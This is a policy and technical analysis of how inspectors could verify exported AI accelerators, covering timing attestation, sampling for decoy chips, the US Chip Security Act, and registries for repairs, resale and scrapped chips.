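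Pioneer, a system that Seshadri, Perrig and colleagues published in 2005, uses a more elaborate timing check to find out whether a computer is running the right software. The verifier sends the computer a nonce and asks for a checksum of the checking program. That program uses the processor so fully that the extra instructions any altered version needs in every loop slow it down, and over many loops the delay becomes long enough to measure. The verifier has to know the exact processor model, and the computer must not be able to get help from a faster one.

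SAGE, by Ivanov, Perrig and colleagues, applies the same method to Nvidia's A100. It needs no secret key in the GPU, so it would still work after someone had extracted the keys for an entire GPU model. It shows that the right code is running but doesn't identify the individual GPU.

Timing may also distinguish individual chips. In 2022 Laor and colleagues demonstrated DrawnApart, a method of tracking people online that timed small drawing tasks on different parts of a graphics processor from inside a web browser. On consumers' computers, processors of the same model gave measurably different results. An inspectorate would have to test whether the differences on a data-centre accelerator persist after a year of use and a change of cooling.

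No published trial seems to have tested any of these methods against a company trying to pass off decoy accelerators. The timings above are also best cases from published specifications. An inspectorate could run such a trial with one rack of H200s, one of H100s and a team allowed to alter the software.

### How many accelerators to test

Testing all 10,000 accelerators would interrupt the whole site, but a random sample can be enough. Suppose 100 of them are decoys. The first accelerator drawn is genuine with probability 9,900/10,000. If it is, the second is genuine with probability 9,899/9,999, and so on. The product of the first 294 of these fractions is the probability that all 294 accelerators are genuine, which is just under 0.05. A sample of 294 therefore has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one decoy.

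| Decoys among 10,000 | Sample if the test always catches a decoy | Sample if it catches a decoy half the time | Sample if it only reads copied stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,588 | about 5,180 | No sample is large enough |
| 100 | 294 | about 590 | No sample is large enough |
| 500 | 59 | about 118 | No sample is large enough |

The required sample size depends mainly on the share of the accelerators that are decoys, and halving that share roughly doubles the sample. The parties to the agreement therefore have to decide how many missing accelerators they are willing to overlook. An H200 in the New Jersey case could have been worth about $42,000, so 100 decoys could conceal the loss of chips worth up to about $4.2 million.

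If a test misses half the decoys, the inspector needs a sample about twice as large to keep the same chance of finding one. If the inspector still tests only 294 accelerators, that chance falls from 95 percent to 77 percent. These figures assume that the test misses decoys at random. If one kind of decoy always passes and another always fails, the company will use only the kind that passes, and testing more accelerators won't help.

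The inspector also has to decide whether to test whole servers. Testing all eight accelerators in each of 37 servers takes 296 tests, slightly more than the 294 in the table. But a company would probably replace whole servers, and 104 decoys would fit in 13 of them. The chance that 37 servers drawn from 1,250 include at least one of those 13 is only about 32 percent. Testing one accelerator in each of 294 servers raises the chance of finding a decoy to 97 percent, and the chance is still about 95 percent if the company has put each decoy in a different server.

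This interrupts eight times as many servers and conflicts with the memory test, which has to run on all eight accelerators at once. The inspector could run the key challenge on one accelerator in each of the 294 servers and the heavier tests on a smaller random group.

The inspector can also spread the work over several visits. A sample of 100 chips has about a 64 percent chance of including at least one of the 100 decoys. Over three visits, with a new random sample each time, the chance rises to about 95 percent if the company leaves its decoys in place. The company would also risk being caught at every visit, though decoys would stay hidden longer on average.

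An inspectorate also has to decide how often to visit each site. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has proposed that accredited private auditors do the inspections. IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* estimates that if auditors visit larger sites more often, about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months. The cost would be about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005 percent of the chips' purchase value.

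That budget comes to roughly $3,000 per visit. If testing a server takes half an hour, the sample of 294 servers takes 147 hours, and $3,000 would pay only about $20 an hour for everyone involved, with nothing left for travel. The estimate must therefore be based on a much lighter check, or on sites much smaller than the one in this example. IAPS treats the figure as an upper bound because competing auditors would look for cheaper methods. Competition could also push auditors towards just counting boxes, so the accreditation rules would have to specify the tests.

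### One set of chips at two sites

A company that owns 5,000 accelerators can declare 5,000 in each of two buildings. If inspectors visit the first building on Monday and the second on Thursday, the company can move the 625 servers that hold them by lorry between the visits. Each count will match the declaration, every machine will start, and every accelerator will sign its challenge. The IAEA calls this borrowing when it happens at nuclear plants, and inspectors would detect it only by comparing the identifiers from both visits.

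Inspecting both buildings at the same hour prevents anyone from moving genuine accelerators from the first to the second between inspections. It also exposes dummies in the second building that relay their challenges to genuine accelerators in the first. Signing takes so little time that one accelerator can answer for two racks, but it can't do two heavy calculations at full speed at once. If both teams start the matrix test at the same moment, an accelerator that needs at least 3.7 seconds for one test would need at least 7.4 seconds for both, and would miss the six-second limit.

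A company with 20 sites is harder to check. If it lacks the accelerators for one site, and inspectors visit two at a time with long notice, it can fill both by moving accelerators from the other 18. Inspecting all 20 at once would require 20 teams. Fewer teams are needed if the notice is shorter than the fastest move between any two sites, including the time to unplug and reinstall the servers. If the two closest sites are three hours apart by road, two hours' notice is short enough.

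Inspectors could also send the heavy calculation to all the sites over the network at the same time, then visit a few at random to confirm that the answers came from the racks. This would let one team test for double use across the whole company, although the network test alone couldn't show where any accelerator was.

### Objections from owners

Even companies with nothing to hide have reasons to resist an on-site inspection. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) warns that on-site inspections in particular may seem intrusive and raise concerns about privacy and sovereignty.

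Downtime is the easiest objection to measure. If 294 servers stop for an hour each, the company loses 2,352 accelerator-hours, or about 0.003 percent of what 10,000 accelerators provide in a year. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that costs about $7,000. However, a large training run can use thousands of accelerators together, and stopping one may stop them all. If one run occupies the whole site, an hour's pause costs $30,000. Companies regularly save the state of a training run to be able to resume after a fault, so the inspectors could ask the company to pause just after a save and then test the whole sample at once.

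Secrecy is more difficult, because the inspectors want to plug a computer into servers that may hold a valuable model or a customer's data. The company can wipe the servers' memory before the test, disconnect their storage, and reload their software afterwards, but it might still suspect that the inspectors' computer contains something harmful. The inspectors could bring two identical computers and let the company pick one for the inspection and keep the other to dismantle. A device hidden in one of them would then have a 50 percent chance of being in the one the company dismantles. This uses up a computer per visit and shows the company how the test works, so the test can't depend on a secret method.

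Inspectors would also see how many machines the company has and perhaps whose they are. They could record only identifiers and test results, and leave customer names off the rack plan. They would still learn the total, because checking it is part of the inspection's purpose. With buddy tags, a country can keep its exact total private by holding spare tags, but an inventory of exported chips doesn't allow this.

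Safety is also a reasonable concern. An AI server weighs well over 100 kilograms and draws several kilowatts, and many newer racks have liquid cooling that could leak. The company's technicians should therefore move and unplug the equipment while the inspector watches. The inspector should handle only the trusted computer and its cable, and both sides should agree beforehand on the test's maximum power.

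### The Chip Security Act

A US bill, the Chip Security Act, could make inspections like these part of export law, but it would also permit much weaker checks. Bill Huizenga, a Republican representative from Michigan, introduced it in the House, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). In June, Huizenga offered a revised text for the House's annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes (Huizenga, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

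The June text would require every covered AI chip or server exported to or moved within a foreign country to have a "chip security mechanism". This must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the product to a country of concern. The Commerce Department could accept any of the following:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination of the company that will use the chips
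- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company or another that the department considers reliable
- timed signals to the chip from a trusted landmark server
- other methods that the department judges able to show, with significant confidence, that nobody has diverted the chip.

The company making the statement must keep continuous, secure control of the chips. A July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee applied this condition to control and operation. The June 2026 text adds repair and disposal, since someone could swap a chip at either stage.

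By early November the Senate's version of the defence bill also contained the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). It was one of three measures on chip exports to China. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to its inclusion, which was the final approval it needed from congressional leaders. Eastland reported this for Business Standard, citing unnamed people who said the three measures had changed very little. Congress had not yet released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass the package.

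Eastland describes the Act as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. This suggests that negotiators kept the choice between the two, but the exact wording will matter. The details below come from the June text unless stated otherwise.

### What the wording allows

The bill does not say what an audit or inventory must include or who must do it. Counting the machines and reading their labels would ordinarily qualify as an inventory, and the staged replicas of 2025 would have passed one. The requirement for "reliable verification" gives the Commerce Department grounds to demand more, such as switching on a random sample and checking the chips' signatures. Companies will probably ask for the cheaper count and label check.

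Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to the word "periodic", arguing that inspections must be random or come at very short notice, or companies can move the evidence before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise and was reading the version that the House committee approved in March, but the June text has the same wording. "Periodic" doesn't rule out surprise visits, so the department could require them without another vote in Congress. If it accepted fixed dates instead, a company could borrow genuine servers for the week of the audit. Choosing machines to inspect at random would not help the auditor then, because they would all be genuine.

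Rehman also objects to the deadlines. The version introduced in May 2025 gave the department 180 days to require security mechanisms, and the current one gives it a year. If the president signs the defence bill in late December 2026, the department would have to report to Congress by late July 2027, propose rules by late September and issue a final rule by the end of that year. A review of stronger mechanisms would be due by the end of 2028, and the department would have until the end of 2030 to require any it chose. It could act sooner in each case.

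The bill's reporting requirement became weaker between March and June. In the March text that Rehman quotes, the final rule "includes" a requirement to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still where it should be. In the June text, the rule "may include" one. *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters explainer in The Standard, describes the bill as requiring chipmakers to notify the government of suspected diversion, but the June text doesn't guarantee this. Without this requirement, an auditor who found replicas might have to tell only the exporter, which has its own reasons not to report them.

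The department also "may" record each exported chip's location and current user, and may require companies to supply this information. Rehman thinks this should be compulsory, partly because a later treaty could use the record. Inspectors need the record even sooner, because comparison with a registry is the only inspection step that detects when one genuine accelerator has been substituted for another. The text also does not specify whether the record would include individual chip identifiers, and a count of each customer's chips would not be enough.

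### Who would carry out the audits

The Commerce Department's export control office is unlikely to do most of the audits itself. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), projects that the bill would add work for ten full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Those employees would write regulations, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate doesn't include a team of overseas inspectors, so exporters would have to arrange and pay for most audits.

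*The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, describes it as requiring companies to verify where their chips are. This would save the government money, but the exporter would be paying to find out whether one of its own customers had broken the law. Supermicro's audit in August 2025 was of this kind, and prosecutors say the auditor was "friendly". IAPS's proposed system of accredited auditors would let the government disqualify an auditor who helped a customer cheat.

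Nvidia, which plans its own visits to customers, is creating the post of chief compliance officer, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* reports that Nvidia first planned for the officer to answer to a board committee, but a week later decided the officer would answer to both the chief executive and the board. The newspaper quotes a management professor who doubts that the post will have much substance.

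Nvidia could be a capable auditor, because it has the sales records, the reference values for attestation and spare machines for timing tests. But it would be auditing its own customers. If an independent auditor chose the servers, held the cable and kept the results, the department could use Nvidia's knowledge without relying on its judgement.

### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill three weeks before the committee vote, objecting to "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warning that rushing them into law could damage trust in American chips (SIA 2026). The objection applies most strongly to the landmark-server option. On-site audits add nothing to the chip, and companies have carried them out for years.

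Opponents also fear that location checks would create security flaws. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the plan to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with a built-in way for officials to decode messages, which the US government promoted in the 1990s. Only one commercial phone ever used it. The Center argues that attackers can easily fake a device's self-reported location, and that nobody has tested such methods at scale.

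That comparison fits a secret access mechanism better than a request for a signature. Attestation uses keys that Nvidia already builds into its GPUs, and a landmark server needs only a signed reply. But the software that handles the requests could have flaws, and a server that holds the locations of thousands of accelerators would be an attractive target for hackers. Physical inspections avoid most of this risk, although the inspector's computer introduces a smaller one.

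The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the bill is flexible because data centres with no internet connection, which a landmark server can't reach, could use on-site audits. The Fund also rejects the charge that the bill requires a kill switch, saying the text explicitly forbids one. The June wording is weaker, providing only that nothing in the section may be construed to *direct* the department to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch. This removes any duty to require one but doesn't clearly prohibit the department from doing so under another power.

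The same list of limits covers location mechanisms that need physical changes to the hardware, so the Act wouldn't direct the department to require the fast-reply circuit that distance bounding needs. Inspectors would still have to control the cable to detect nearby relays.

Nvidia seems to have been less doubtful in private. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that company representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises the article, adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm Foster's account. Nvidia has since required its overseas cloud partners to use its own tracking software. This makes it harder to claim that tracking is infeasible, but it doesn't show that a smuggler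 couldn't defeat the software.

Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in September that signals to the chip would be the cheapest of the main options. Companies with connected data centres may therefore prefer them to audits. Inspectors would benefit most from using the signals to choose which sites to visit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests timed signals for routine monitoring and a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong. The signals reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, so some visits should go to sites whose accelerators have never returned a signal.

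The June text would also require the Commerce Department to estimate the cost of defeating these mechanisms on a large scale. Most published work on tags lacks this figure, as do all the accounts of audits at AI data centres. The first estimate would be due two years after the Act becomes law. The department may put it in a classified annex, which would keep it from smugglers but probably also from independent auditors.

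## Repairs, scrapped items and readings that do not match

An inspector compares each accelerator with a registry entry written months or years earlier. Since then the owner may have replaced the accelerator, moved it to another server, sold it or thrown it away for ordinary reasons. If nobody records these changes, an honest site looks like one that has swapped its chips, and a site that did swap them can claim it made an ordinary change.

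### How fast the records go out of date

Data centres don't seem to publish how many accelerators they replace each year, but related figures suggest a range. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a large model on up to 16,384 H100s. At that rate, a site with 100,000 accelerators would have about 17,300 interruptions a year, or one every 30 minutes. Many would need only a restart, so the number of replacements is probably much lower.

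IBM has reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many failures needing vendor repair, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures. If that rate is per server, a site with 12,500 eight-GPU servers would have 3,000 to 7,500 failures a year. If it is per chip, the total would be 24,000 to 60,000, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's figure.

Suppose the site replaces 3,000 accelerators a year. Each replacement takes one identity out of service and adds another, so there are 6,000 changes a year, or about 16 a day. If technicians replace a whole eight-GPU baseboard each time, there are 48,000 changes a year.

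If staff forget to record one replacement in 50, after three years the site will have 180 accelerators that don't match their entries. An inspector who tests 294 accelerators at random then has about a 41 percent chance of finding at least one mismatch, even though nobody has cheated.

Spare chips need entries too. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) projects, from two and a half years of error data on a large AI system called Delta, that bigger systems would need 5 to 20 percent more GPUs to cover failures. For this site, that means 5,000 to 20,000 spares. An owner who had sold 1,000 accelerators could claim they were in the storeroom, so inspectors should include the storeroom in their random draw and test the chosen spares in a working server.

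### Certificates that list a computer's parts

A platform certificate is a signed list of the parts in one particular computer, usually issued by its manufacturer. The current standard, the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2026), allows each entry to include a part's maker, model and serial number. In the NIST guide *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022) tried out such certificates on laptops, servers and hard drives from several companies.

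The certificate identifies the key of a security chip inside the computer, usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A certificate copied to another computer fails the check because that computer's chip holds a different key. Dell's tool for servers first checks the certificate's signature, then challenges the server to prove it holds the matching private key. It scans the parts and compares them with the list only after these checks. It reports any swapped or missing part as a mismatch and logs both what the factory installed and what the scan found.

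Diamond and colleagues simulated a swap by giving Intel's tool the records of a different computer, which the tool rejected. They also changed the hardware of a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and their monitoring system detected the change. They state that this was not a red-team exercise, in which specialists try to defeat the system. The scan generally relies on what the parts report, so an obvious attack would be to install a part that reports the serial number of the one it replaced. The Seagate hard drives were better protected because each signed a fresh challenge with its own key. An entry for an AI accelerator should therefore include its public key as well as its serial number.

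After a repair, the original certificate no longer matches the computer. A delta certificate records the change and refers back to the original, so a verifier can follow every change since the computer left the factory. Diamond and colleagues note that the owner generally issues the delta certificate. This arrangement works for a company worried about outsiders tampering with its computers, but an owner under inspection could sell an accelerator and sign a delta certificate that makes the sale look like a repair.

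Two companies in the project signed the new records themselves rather than letting the owner sign them. Intel's service issues new records but relies on the configuration the owner uploads. Dell's technicians record changes to its servers on site, and Dell signs the new list. Dell's arrangement is closer to what an inspectorate needs, because someone other than the owner has seen the machine.

### One failed accelerator

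Suppose accelerator A fails and a technician replaces it with accelerator B from the storeroom.

| Day | What happens | Registry entry for A | Registry entry for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A stops working. The owner challenges all eight accelerators in the server and saves the replies. | Installed, reported faulty | Spare |
| 3 | The maker's technician checks B's identity, fits it, and seals A in a numbered bag. | Removed, bag number recorded | Awaiting confirmation |
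| 3 | The server restarts and fails its check, because its certificate still lists A. | No change | No change |
| 3 | The owner and the technician both sign a delta certificate that replaces A with B. The server passes, and B signs a fresh challenge from the registry. | No change | Installed in this server |
| 20 | The repair centre receives A, checks the bag and confirms A's identity. | At the repair centre | No change |
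| 60 | The centre repairs A or sends it for destruction. | Spare, or awaiting destruction | No change |

The server should fail its check on day 3. If it passes before anyone has signed the delta certificate, either B is imitating A or the check doesn't cover accelerators.

When a chip is replaced, its registry entry stays open until somebody accounts for the original. Otherwise, the owner could report a working accelerator as faulty, get a free replacement and sell the original. The registry should set a deadline, perhaps 90 days, and count any chip still unaccounted for after that as missing.

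*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that chips could log when they are switched on and off, and that owners should have to explain the gaps at inspections. Such a log would also help test repair claims. If the owner says A failed on 1 March but its log shows normal operation until 20 March, the owner has to explain the difference.

### Resale

A resale is harder to track than a repair because the chip leaves the site for good. If only the seller has to report the sale, it can name a buyer that doesn't exist, and if only the buyer has to, a smuggler won't report it.

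The registry could keep the accelerator on the seller's account until the buyer has it sign a challenge at its new address. This would give the seller a reason to choose a buyer who will complete the transfer. An honest seller whose buyer goes bankrupt or refuses to cooperate should be able to close the entry by producing the contract and shipping records. The registry would then list the accelerator as untraced, not as sold.

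Resellers often split up equipment. If a reseller buys 100 servers with eight accelerators each and sells the accelerators separately, a single entry for the whole lot is useless after the first sale. Each of the 800 accelerators needs its own transfer, and the servers need delta certificates to show that the accelerators have been removed.

### Reusing the identity of a scrapped chip

An owner can hide a working accelerator by falsely reporting it as scrapped. The owner then ships it abroad, and inspectors stop looking for it because the registry lists it as destroyed.

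Broken accelerators can also serve as decoys. Suppose a company has 1,000 accelerators, 30 of them fail, and the maker sends 30 replacements. The company diverts the replacements and leaves the broken ones in the racks, where their labels and any applied tags still match. Some may even sign a challenge, because a GPU with faulty memory can still have a working key. An inspector who relied on labels and signatures could count 1,000 accelerators and find nothing wrong. A timed workload would expose the broken ones, and the maker's delivery records would show that the company has received 1,030.

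The same proposal recommends that owners discard failed devices verifiably, for example by sending them to a trusted facility for destruction, but gives no procedure. A photograph of a crushed chip is poor evidence, since any crushed chip of that model looks much the same. A company could buy a dead GPU from a repair shop, engrave a working GPU's serial number on it and have the dead one destroyed instead.

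The facility therefore has to identify each accelerator before destroying it. This is easy if the chip can still sign a challenge. If the chip is completely dead, the facility needs an identifier that can be read without powering the chip, such as a resin patch applied while it still worked. A sealed, numbered container should protect the chip on the way to the facility.

The machine has to destroy the silicon. Drilling a hole through the circuit board leaves a processor that a technician can move to another board, and even a hole through the package may miss the circuits that hold the key. Shredding the whole package also prevents anyone from salvaging the memory. The facility and an independent witness then sign a record containing the chip's identifier, and the maker revokes the chip's certificate.

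The registry should permanently keep the entry for a scrapped item. If a device responds to a challenge using the key of a chip that was supposedly shredded, either the facility destroyed the wrong chip or somebody copied the key. Without the entry, this response would look the same as one from a chip that nobody ever enrolled.

Makers may object that they need failed chips for fault analysis. They could receive the chips before destruction, as long as they confirm each chip's identity on arrival and remain responsible for the chip until it is destroyed.

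### Counting destroyed tanks

Arms control inspectors faced a similar problem with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, which limited tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other weapons. Countries over the limits had to destroy the excess. In June 1991 BDM, the contractor that had tested tags for missiles, assessed whether inspectors could use manufacturers' serial numbers to monitor compliance.

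The treaty already required a country to keep a working register of the serial numbers of equipment awaiting destruction and to show it to inspectors. Hill and colleagues report BDM's recommendation that NATO countries compare each new number with a database of those already destroyed, so that the Soviet Union couldn't claim credit twice for one tank. Inspectors could check the numbers on the main components before and after destruction, or possibly only afterwards, instead of watching every tank get cut up. They should count every item by type even if they read only a sample of the numbers.

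For large groups of ground equipment, BDM wanted a sample big enough to give 95 percent confidence of detecting cheating if 5 percent of the items were false. In a group of 200 tanks with 10 false ones, that means checking 51. By the same rule, at a site that scrapped 3,000 accelerators a year, or about 250 a month, inspectors would check a little over 50 each month. Ideally the facility would confirm every identity, and inspectors would repeat the check on the sample.

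BDM was much more pessimistic about tagging weapons still in service. In August 1991 it called tagging a large share of the equipment in operational units impractical and probably non-negotiable. It did recommend tags for combat aircraft and attack helicopters, and hoped that later talks would let inspectors read serial numbers on ground equipment in permanent storage or awaiting disposal.

Hill and colleagues give few reasons for the judgement on operational units. The treaty required serial numbers only for equipment that was being destroyed, so wider tracking needed a new agreement. BDM had proposed trying out tags on 20 to 40 pieces of equipment during a training exercise, and many vendors offered to supply the tags free. Members of the US Army's headquarters and the Joint Chiefs' staff strongly opposed the trial, and BDM put the work on hold in November 1990 because no one in the Defense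 Department had agreed to sponsor it. The judgement that tracking was "impractical" was therefore not based on a field test.

An owner gives up little when inspectors examine equipment it is about to destroy, so AI companies may accept strict checks on failed accelerators well before they accept tags on working ones. These checks would be a reasonable place to start, although a list of destroyed chips is useful only alongside a list of chips produced.

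### When a reading does not match

The inspector first has to distinguish a mismatch from an unfinished reading, the only kind of failure Merkle and colleagues had in their trials. An unfinished reading isn't evidence of a swap, but it doesn't rule one out.

If the item still fails, the inspector can follow these steps:

1. Save the failed reading, clean the tag and read it again, up to a limit set before the visit. If possible, use a second reader. If a GPU doesn't answer a challenge, restart it and send a new one. Cui found that the GPU System Processor, a small processor inside newer Nvidia GPUs, was their most vulnerable hardware component, so silence may be only a fault.
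2. Look for a recorded repair. If a GPU gives a valid answer with the wrong identity, another reading won't help, because restarting a chip doesn't change its key. Accept only records that the owner filed before the inspectors announced their visit.
3. Examine the tag and its surroundings under a microscope and photograph any damage. BDM's reader for the reflective particle tag had a video microscope for this purpose.
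4. Check a second identity. If the tag fails, challenge the key, and if the key fails, read the tag. A match on the second identity makes a swap less likely, but a damaged tag that also served as a seal still needs explaining.
5. Hold the item. Disconnect the server, seal it in a cage under a camera, and let nobody repair it. At $3 an hour for each accelerator, holding an eight-GPU server costs the owner about $576 a day.
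6. If the cause is still unknown after a fixed period, such as a week, send the evidence to someone who doesn't work for the owner or the auditor. That person can order a laboratory examination and a wider sample of the site.

Diamond and colleagues' system automatically opened an incident record when a check failed, and they assigned the record to security staff. Inspectors should have a similar record and keep a copy outside the company, since the employee who closes the incident may also have made the swap.

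If the item turns out to be genuine, the inspector can replace its damaged tag, but this counts as a new enrolment. The inspector should keep the old tag and both sets of readings in case a pattern emerges.

### Telling wear from tampering

No single sign is conclusive, but several together usually point one way.

| What to compare | Wear | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier scores | A gradual decline over several visits | A sudden drop since the last visit |
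| Position of the damage | Exposed corners and places that people touch | Along a lid, a screw or the edge of the tag |
| Shape of the damage | Scattered scratches and dents | A clean cut, a missing piece or a replaced patch |
| Nearby items | Similar damage on other servers in the rack | One damaged server among sound ones |
| Surface around the tag | Dust and old dirt | Solvent marks, fresh paint or new resin |

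A careful attacker could make a cut and then scratch the whole tag to hide it. The inspector should therefore fail any tag too worn to show a cut, even if its score is still above the threshold. Replacing tags before they become that worn reduces disputes.

Inspectors who tolerate false alarms can't rely on the yearly number of failed tags to reveal a swap. Suppose 1 percent of a site's 100,000 tags fail each year through wear, and inspectors record all 1,000 failures as wear. If the company swaps 20 accelerators, the total rises to 1,020. Chance alone can easily move the total by 60 in either direction, so an increase of 20 wouldn't stand out.

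Inspectors can find the swaps only by investigating individual failures. If they pick a tenth of the 1,020 at random and put each through the full procedure, they have about an 88 percent chance of including at least one of the 20 swaps. With only five swaps, the chance is about 41 percent.

The company can also deliberately cause false alarms by scuffing a few hundred genuine tags. This can persuade inspectors that the tags are unreliable and overload the people who investigate failures. Inspectors should compare failure rates between sites that use the same tag and equipment. If one site's failure rate is three times that of the others, they should investigate a larger share of its failures, and the company should pay for the extra work.
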